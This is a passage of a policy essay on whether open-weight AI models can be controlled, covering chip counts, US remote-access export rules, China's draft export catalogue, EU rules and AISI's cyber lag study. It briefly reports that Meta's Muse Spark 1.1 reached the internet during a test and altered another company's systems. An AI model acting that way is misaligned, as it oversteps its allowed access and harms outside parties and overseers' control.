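Users of an open-weight model still need the hardware to run it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was by far the largest open-weight model at its release. At 4 bits per weight, a common format for running large models, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes. Holding the weights alone requires 18 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or 35 at 8 bits per weight.

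GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so in practice she would rent three servers. Their 24 chips would have about 500 GB of memory left for the text the model is working on. At $2 an hour per chip, the servers would cost about $420,000 a year, which a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal gang can afford.

The three servers can process about 2 billion tokens a day. This assumes that the model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, like the invented Heron, and that the chips average a tenth of their peak speed because they often stand idle while data moves in and out of memory. An agent that reads files and writes code all day might use 5 million tokens, so the servers could support about 400 agents. A million agents would need nearly 60,000 chips.

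The scarcity of chips limits how widely anyone can use an open-weight model, including for harm, but it doesn't protect against misuse that takes only one good answer.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers had at the end of 2025. It converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same peak speed, and counts all the computing power the developers used for research, training and inference.

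| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI had about 17 times as much computing power as it had two years earlier. In 2025 it split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion users. For comparison, Z.AI's $216 million would have rented about 12,000 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each.

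The five developers still didn't have most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of those were running. The five estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the capacity that was running. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but it rented much of it out to other companies and used some of the rest to choose what people see on its services.

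A rich newcomer could rent a large number of chips, but would have to outbid very wealthy competitors. By May 2026, rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year, and Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use data centres belonging to its rival xAI. Computing power may also become more concentrated. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's computing power and quadrupled theirs each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can continue without an economic transformation.

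Computing power is also unevenly spread between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and others, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its database and China 15 per cent, though the database covered only a minority of the world's systems.

Chips are much easier to govern than files. Unlike a copy of a file, a chip has to be manufactured and costs thousands of dollars. Officials can count chips, block sales to particular buyers, and find a large data centre by how much electricity it uses. Girish Sastry and others made this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and stressed how few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

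A government can't easily take back chips after allowing their export. But the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and if it keeps tripling every year, a foreign buyer that gets no more chips will have a third of its original share after one year and a ninth after two. Controls on new chips can therefore matter even when a country already has many old ones.

### The rule of November 2026

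American export controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a foreign data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, had advised that selling computing capacity as a service did not fall under its rules.

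On 19 November 2026 the government narrowed the gap with an interim final rule, a rule that takes effect before the public can comment. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to a company based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

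The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates like this:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as 989 × 16 = 15,824 units. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s.

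Running at 40 per cent of their peak performance, 758 H100s can perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in four months, or the pre-training of V4 in about a year. Matching the largest Chinese runs would take two years, and matching Grok 4 would take 53 years. Even if perfectly enforced, the rule would let Chinese companies rent enough computing power abroad to train models that were impressive in 2024, and would mainly restrict their attempts to keep up with the frontier.

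The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts selling a large amount of computing to a Chinese company, its operator now needs permission. Operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get it, according to VOA (2026), and BIS will consider each request individually. A separate part of the rule, which has an exception for American companies, requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on.

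The same document abolishes an earlier control on the export of model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out. The US government has in effect replaced a restriction on model files with one on computing hardware. The earlier control was part of a Biden administration rule that was never enforced.

The remote-access rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought a new law was needed. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds the odd detail that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A data-centre operator that loses a valuable customer might well ask a court whether BIS can regulate a service as if it were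 an export.

Enforcement also depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. The rule covers access through intermediaries, but the market in Claude accounts shows that intermediaries can be good at hiding a buyer. A buyer who wants thousands of chips for months is harder to hide, because they have to sign a large contract and pay a large bill.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The first reports of the rule's effects come from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters article in The Business Times that relies on unnamed sources. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed the date. One source attributed part of the delay to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and thought the new rule could push the release into the first quarter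 of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported this, so it can hardly explain the original delay.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It usually puts out a major release about every six months. According to one source, it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. The loss may be only partial, since BIS may grant some licences. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe, but the rule applies to data centres there too.

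The Information reported that Moonshot had already abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At the $2 an hour and 40 per cent of peak speed assumed above for H100s, $150 million would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the largest Chinese run. If Moonshot used the same share of its computing power for final runs as Z.AI, about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would go into a released model, so the deal would have paid for roughly one very large Chinese model and the experiments behind it.

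Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation slow the post-training that goes into smaller updates, while limits on rented chips slow the pre-training of new flagship models. Updates have continued so far. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, and Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI claims a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Moonshot has reportedly responded to the safeguards on Claude and OpenAI's models by distilling Google's and Meta's instead.

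A longer wait for K4 would also lengthen the average lag of open-weight models, unless another developer released a stronger one in the meantime. With six months between releases, the average lag is three months longer than the lag at release. With a year between releases, it is six months longer. But the rule doesn't apply to American developers, so Amazon, for example, could shorten the lag again with a successor to Ergo.

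### A 25-fold gap and a four-month lag

The open-weight developers' record is a serious problem for the view that computing power decides who is ahead. Their largest models used about 25 times less training compute than Grok 4, yet open-weight models have trailed the frontier by only about four months on Epoch AI's main measure. If computing power matters so much, a gap that large would seem to call for a longer lead.

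How long a lead to expect depends on how fast the leaders are moving. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the follower has *G* times less of it than the leader, and the leader's grows by a factor of *r* each year, then

lag in years = ln(G) ÷ ln(r)

Ho and colleagues estimated that methods improve sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Multiplying the two rates gives an *r* of about 30. If the leaders stopped enlarging their training runs, *r* would fall to 6.

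| Gap in effective compute (*G*) | Assumption | Lag if *r* = 30 | Lag if *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | The published estimates, with equally good methods | 11 months | 22 months |
| 6.25 | The same, but distillation makes the follower's compute four times as effective | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5 | The leader needs only a fifth of Grok 4's compute | 6 months | 11 months |
| 1.25 | Both adjustments | under 1 month | 1.5 months |

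The third row is based on GPT-5, which performed about as well as Grok 4 with around a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the frontier requires, and replacing it with a more efficient model leaves much less to explain. The remaining gap may be larger or smaller than fivefold, since nobody has reliable figures for the latest closed models. Epoch AI has estimated compute from benchmark scores, but those estimates can't help measure the gap because they are based on the assumption that compute and capability go together.

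Distillation can explain much of the rest if Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold gain is right. ChinaTalk adds that FLOP counts understate the capability of mixture-of-experts models, which Chinese developers favour because they are short of chips. This design helps the followers catch up only to the extent that they use it better than the leaders do.

Epoch AI uses an example from biology to show how much followers can gain from knowing that something is possible. Within seven months of the debut of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold with only general information about how AlphaFold worked. It scored 80 on a test where AlphaFold scored 90, and used perhaps half the compute. But leaders can also learn from followers, particularly when the followers publish their weights, and a developer who understands a new idea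 immediately still has to train a model with it. If training takes three months, a developer who starts on the day of the leader's release will trail by roughly four months at best.

Rented chips help to explain how Chinese companies could manage training runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the experiments behind them, under export controls. They don't narrow the 25-fold gap, because Epoch AI estimates the size of a training run regardless of where the chips are. If renting was essential to keeping up, the lag should grow during 2027 as the November rule takes effect. If the lag doesn't grow, and BIS has enforced the rule, the case for controlling the frontier through chips will look considerably weaker.

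A short lag doesn't show that the followers could have made the same advances first. Epoch AI observes that modern language models, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models were developed by OpenAI and Google, two of the companies with the most computing power.

The lead may also grow. If AI systems take over more of the research, the developers with the most chips can run the most of those systems. Tang Jie of Z.AI, who has reason to be optimistic about Chinese AI, said in early 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

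### Smuggled chips, Huawei's chips and training over the internet

Smugglers have probably supplied China with a good deal of computing power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a median of 140,000. By comparison, OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers, and some of the chips were less powerful than an H100.

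Amodei thought that someone might hide $1 billion of chips. At $20,000 each, that is 50,000 H100s, which could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten months at 40 per cent of their peak speed, with no chips free for experiments or customers in that time. Smuggling on this scale could therefore produce one very large model, perhaps a dangerous one. It couldn't support a company that competes at the frontier year after year, because the company would have to keep smuggling in new chips as its competitors upgraded.

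Huawei's chips could matter more, because no foreign government can stop a Chinese company from buying them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. In May SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. If it has reached between half and all of that target, Horinger has the equivalent of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. In theory, Horinger could do a training run the size of Grok 4's in five to ten months.

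Such a cluster is hard to keep working for that long. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train on Huawei's chips in 2025 and gave up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese chips are catching up in their specifications and that developers can train on them at extra cost. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that China still can't make enough chips for training, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether they can sustain long runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the restrictions could eventually make Chinese developers less dependent on foreign chips.

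If Huawei succeeds, the United States will lose much of its influence over the frontier, but the frontier could still be controlled. Huawei's chips would be expensive and housed in large buildings, and the Chinese government could decide who used them.

Training over the internet would be a better way to escape every government, since it needs no large building, but the obstacle is the traffic between machines. In the simplest method, each machine trains on different text and then exchanges its changes to all the weights with the others. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, those changes total 20 GB and take 27 minutes to send over a home connection with an upload speed of 100 megabits a second. Heron's trillion parameters would take 44 hours. Newer methods exchange changes less often and compress them, so traffic is no longer an absolute barrier.

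In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using servers on three continents. By the 6ND rule (6 × parameters × tokens), the training took 6 × 10²² FLOP, about one eight-thousandth as much as Grok 4. The participants used servers with H100 chips rather than home computers. Someone who wanted to match Grok 4 this way would still need tens of thousands of good chips, even if they were spread across many places.

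Developers are more likely to use these methods to join a few medium-sized data centres. Five sites just below the November rule's threshold could together match the largest Chinese training run within about five months. BIS foresaw this, and the rule counts the combined capacity of data centres that share work. But officials would have to discover that five apparently separate customers in different countries were training the same model. Matching Grok 4's training run in a year would take more than 50 such sites, which would be much harder to hide.

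A Chinese company may also be able to get a licence. In January 2026, ten months before it restricted remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on direct sales of some advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

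## Whether new releases of weights can be restricted

Chip licences affect which models a Chinese company can train, but not what it does with them afterwards. A government that wants to keep a finished model private needs power over the company that would release it. The third premise of the argument that control is lost implies that no government has enough of this power, because there are too many suppliers to stop.

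The most important suppliers in 2026 were the four firms whose published weights were no more than about eight months behind the best closed models.

| Publisher | Country | Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | 175 days |
| Z.AI | China | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 | about 8 months |

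(The lags come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.)

A looser standard would add Alibaba, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Meta, and perhaps a few more. Six of these eight firms are Chinese and two are American, so two governments have legal authority over all of them. Each release was also a deliberate act by an identifiable company. No anonymous group or volunteer project is known to have trained and published a model this close to the frontier.

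### Firms that changed course

Meta published the weights of most of its Llama models but initially kept its next family, Muse, closed. In August 2026 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta also plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, although version 1.1 is closed.

Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported on 17 November that Alibaba had unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

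Bloomberg's reporters connect these changes with a Chinese government proposal in October to ban the export of some AI hacking tools. The timing fits, but the proposal can't explain everything, because Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. Companies also have their own reasons. The security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which is bad publicity for any company that publishes weights. Alibaba can also charge more for a flagship model that no other company can host.

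Reducing a model's hacking ability is a much weaker step than withholding its weights, because users can train some of that ability back in. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving material on offensive hacking out of training was a good balance of cost and effect, but that no current method removes the risk completely.

### What China proposed

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it to an American company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 more entries, 23 of them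 on AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of these AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

One entry in the licensed group covers the core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk, this means a model's weights and important intermediate versions of them, its source code, its design, and the methods for training it and running it faster. A model falls under the entry if it meets any of three tests.

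| Test | Chinese models that met it by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP | None, by Epoch AI's estimates |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| A place in the global top ten for performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure | Depends on the ranking |

The parameter test matters because Chinese developers favour mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, judging by its name, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. By the 6ND rule, Alibaba would have to train it on 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 175 trillion tokens to meet the compute test, more than five times what DeepSeek used for V4. A rule based only on compute would therefore not have covered the largest Chinese models.

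Other entries depend on a model's training data rather than its size. The draft would prohibit the export of models that companies train on China's "core data" and offer as a service, and would require a licence for those trained on "important data". The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. JT&N describes an exception that applies if such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, the developer takes security measures, and the model neither reproduces the data nor gains much research ability from them in the relevant field. For a model trained on as much text as V4, 0.1 per cent is 33 billion tokens, so the other conditions probably matter more.

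The draft also restricts tools for attack more tightly than tools that defenders need. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI-driven generation of malicious code among the technologies that would be prohibited, if it meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would only need a licence.

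### An automatic licence to publish

Exemptions would limit the reach of these rules. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, or access to a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to a model). But JT&N explains that a Chinese company may be exporting technology if it hands the weights themselves to a customer abroad, even if it keeps the intellectual property.

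Publishing new weights is also an export, since China's commerce ministry lists open-sourcing among the exports that would qualify for easier treatment. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that the ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing, so in most cases a company could export as soon as it filed the paperwork. The same treatment would apply to a Chinese company that runs a restricted model in its own data centre abroad.

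Under an automatic licence, anyone can still publish, but the government learns in advance what is coming out, and officials have a procedure that they can later make less automatic. They could also move a technology from the licensed list to the prohibited one. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow, though it isn't doing so.

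Officials may not use the procedure well. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* explains that, under the existing catalogue, an exporter of restricted technology applies to the provincial commerce department before signing a contract, officials review the technology, and the exporter applies again for the licence once both sides have signed. Companies rarely did this, even when the catalogue's wording seemed to cover them, partly because they found it hard to tell which technologies it meant. The procedure is also poorly suited to publishing weights, because a company that posts them online has no contract and doesn't know who will receive them.

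### Registration since October

From the day Announcement 48 was published until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register before they export any of the 40 technologies. This includes exports they had begun but not finished. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses its use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and in other cases the ministry may specify.

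ChinaTalk finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions and suggests that the government wants better data before it decides what to license. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be how the ministry plans to learn of open-weight releases. The clause about foreign control also keeps developers from escaping Beijing's rules by moving abroad. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore, but the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. A developer that moved to avoid the rules could expect similar trouble.

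Registering has not been hard so far. Within a week of the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to open-source their models and license them overseas. The Next Web had not verified this, and neither company had replied to Reuters (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). The account was trying to reassure the industry, so it had a reason to pick easy cases. Moonshot's publication of K3.1 Pro in November is better evidence that the new system lets strong models through.

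The consultation closed on 15 November, and Bloomberg still called the rules a draft two days later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also calls them a draft. It is dated 3 December, but the law firm seems to have written it during the consultation. No final catalogue is known to have been issued by early December, which left registration as the only new duty in force.

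### Getting round the thresholds

A developer can avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion, with little loss of quality. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.AI all had models near or above one trillion parameters but none above two trillion, so they could stay below the limit. That would be harder for Alibaba, which announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

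The ranking test should catch a strong model of any size, but the draft doesn't name a ranking, and different testers disagree about the order. Akin notes that the model's position counts at the time of export. A developer could therefore delay export until the model drops out of the top ten. Kimi K3 had slipped to tenth on Vals AI's index by September, so a few more weeks might have been enough on that index. It might still have ranked in the top ten for usage or for some specialised skill, and an official who wanted to catch a model could nearly always find a ranking that did so. The vagueness gives the ministry more power and makes the rule less predictable for companies.

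A company could also publish before the rule became final, since the controls wouldn't cover technology that was already public. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies an incentive to rush out large models. The automatic licence weakens that incentive, but a company that doubts it will be granted one might still prefer to publish now. Announcing limits on publication in advance may therefore lead to more releases in the short run.

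China's Ministry of Commerce says it will remove technologies from its export-control catalogue as they become outdated, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Removing outdated technologies makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but not for keeping a dangerous ability private.

### What the United States and Europe require

American law doesn't generally require a developer to get permission before publishing weights. The Commerce Department abolished its export control on weights in November, and that control had exempted published weights anyway. California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as China's draft, but to determine which developers must disclose their safety practices.

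The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review for advanced models, about which little is public. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in August that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He thinks this omission was partly a success for the companies behind the open letters of July. Those companies had campaigned against restricting Chinese models, which some officials had suggested as retaliation for alleged distillation. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but doesn't see why they should be exempt from testing.

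MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake let it reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that Meta should test that version at least as rigorously as a closed model, and if anything more so, because Meta couldn't switch it off after an accident.

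Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that users can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. That is true, but the host of a closed model can notice and respond. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked, which a proper test would have to determine.

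A mandatory American rule against publication might also fail in court. In Junger v. Daley, a dispute over the export of encryption software, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts haven't settled whether it also protects model weights, which are harder to see as a message from one person to another. The protection isn't absolute, so a narrow rule about a demonstrated danger would be more likely to survive than a ban on releasing any model above a certain size.

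The European Union already treats the strongest open models much like closed ones. Its AI Act spares developers of open-source models some paperwork, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of China's proposed figure. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Pre-training DeepSeek's larger V4 model took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. The law also counts post-training, which was elaborate for V4, so the total may well exceed the threshold.

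| | China (October draft) | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking, plus tests of data and use | Those whose developers join a voluntary review, apparently only closed ones | Those that pose a systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Duty before publishing weights | An automatic licence in most cases | None in general | Tests and measures to reduce risk |
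| Power to stop a release | Refuse the licence or prohibit the export | Informal pressure, or new rules that may face a court challenge | Order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU |

The European Commission can also order a recall, though this has no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. Its authority covers the European market, so a developer elsewhere can try to avoid it by excluding Europeans. Meta did this in the terms for Llama 4, which gave companies and individuals based in the EU no right to use its models. They could still obtain the files, and everyone else was free to use them. Europe's rules can therefore keep a law-abiding European company from using a model without stopping the developer from publishing it.

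### Banning use and preventing publication

The American debate about Chinese models often mixes up these two aims. A ban on using Kimi K3 would prohibit companies in the United States from running a model that is already available worldwide. Preventing the publication of Kimi K4 would keep its weights from the public, and only China's government or Moonshot itself can easily do that.

MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that a ban on use would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. MacCarthy replies that criminals need places to find the model and computers to run it on, and that American law applies to Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. He compares such a ban to laws against guns and child pornography, which reduce harm even though some people break them.

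They are talking about different offenders. An American swindler who would have got the model from a popular website may well give up if the site removes it. A ban won't stop a foreign spy agency or a gang with a few servers of its own. MacCarthy concedes that the difficulty lies offshore, where American law is hard to enforce. His comparison with guns also works less well for the most dangerous uses. A gun ban can save many lives even if some criminals keep their guns, but a single group that makes a pathogen could do as much damage as a thousand such groups.

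A ban on use might still reduce publication by making it less rewarding. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains what Chinese companies and their government gain from open release. It attracts attention, which helps startups find investors and staff. It puts Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. It also frees the developer's chips for training the next model, because other people run the current one on their own hardware. An American ban would take away some foreign customers, but those in other countries would remain, and Chinese developers would still be short of chips.

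### One publisher is enough

The strongest version of the argument that suppliers can't be stopped accepts that each one could be stopped individually. If seven firms hold back a model that is good at hacking and an eighth publishes an equally good one, the seven lose customers and the public gets the ability anyway. Each firm knows this when it decides whether to publish. Restraint by the others may even make publishing more tempting, because the last firm still doing it gets all the attention that eight used to share.

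If each of the eight firms again has an independent 20 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous ability within a year, the chance that none of them does so is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Suppose instead that two governments decide, each for all its own firms, and that each has the same 20 per cent chance of allowing such a release. The chance of a year without one rises to 0.8², or 64 per cent. The chance of five years without one is 11 per cent, compared with about one in 7,500 when the firms decide.

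The true figure for Beijing today would be far higher than 20 per cent, because it wants most of these releases. A government can also make every firm's restraint useless by ordering or encouraging one to publish. But the calculation shows why it matters who decides. Eight competitors can hardly trust one another to hold back, whereas two governments could negotiate restrictions. That would be difficult, but states have restricted other dangerous technologies through negotiation.

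Replacing a publisher that stops releasing weights is also expensive. Z.AI spent $216 million on research and training compute in one year and was still months behind the frontier. A newcomer would need similar funding, chips and staff, and a reason to give the model away. But as costs fall, more organisations will be able to afford any fixed level of capability, so a government that stops today's eight firms would only delay the release of models at that level.

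Webster argues that China's government can certainly stop its companies from releasing weights, so it must have judged the risks of V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, because it already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to change it. The draft's ban on attack tools fits that view. So do talks reported in July between officials and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that these talks covered models the companies hadn't yet released.

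China's commerce ministry says it wants to work with other countries against the spread of AI technology and loss of control over it. The American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, and MacCarthy thinks they could cooperate on narrow technical dangers, as they already do against online scams. He would make access to the American market conditional on safety tests for all models, open and closed, which would give Washington something to bargain with. Washington would also have to restrain its own companies, because it could hardly ask Beijing to hold back Kimi K4 while Amazon and Meta remained free to publish models just as strong.

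## What a delay of some months is worth

Limits on publishing weights would probably delay the spread of a dangerous ability rather than prevent it, and the lag of open-weight models already delays that spread by some months. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this delay an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She wants people to use it to build defences.

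Toner was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep models that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious people indefinitely. She thinks that would fail because any fixed ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

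The buffer can begin before the ability exists, if people see it coming:

adaptation buffer = date when an ability is widely available − date when people can clearly foresee it

Holding back a release lengthens the buffer, and so does better testing, because it gives earlier warning. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm that an ability would do at a given level of spread.

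The delay is long enough only where people can build and install defences before the ability spreads. If the delay is six months, a defence that takes four months is ready in time. One that takes five years leaves the public exposed for four and a half years instead of five. If the chance of a successful attack is 2 per cent in each exposed year, the delay lowers the total chance from 9.6 to 8.7 per cent, a worthwhile reduction that few people would call control.

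### The buffer for hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how long defenders have before open-weight models catch up. It tested two such models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short beginner-to-expert tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4-Pro.

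AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which was at least seven months behind on this attack.

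In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months, so defenders seem to be getting less time. AISI warned against applying its result to abilities other than hacking. It also said the figure doesn't predict when open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

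No one was defending the simulated network, so a real, well-guarded one would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and an attacker might.

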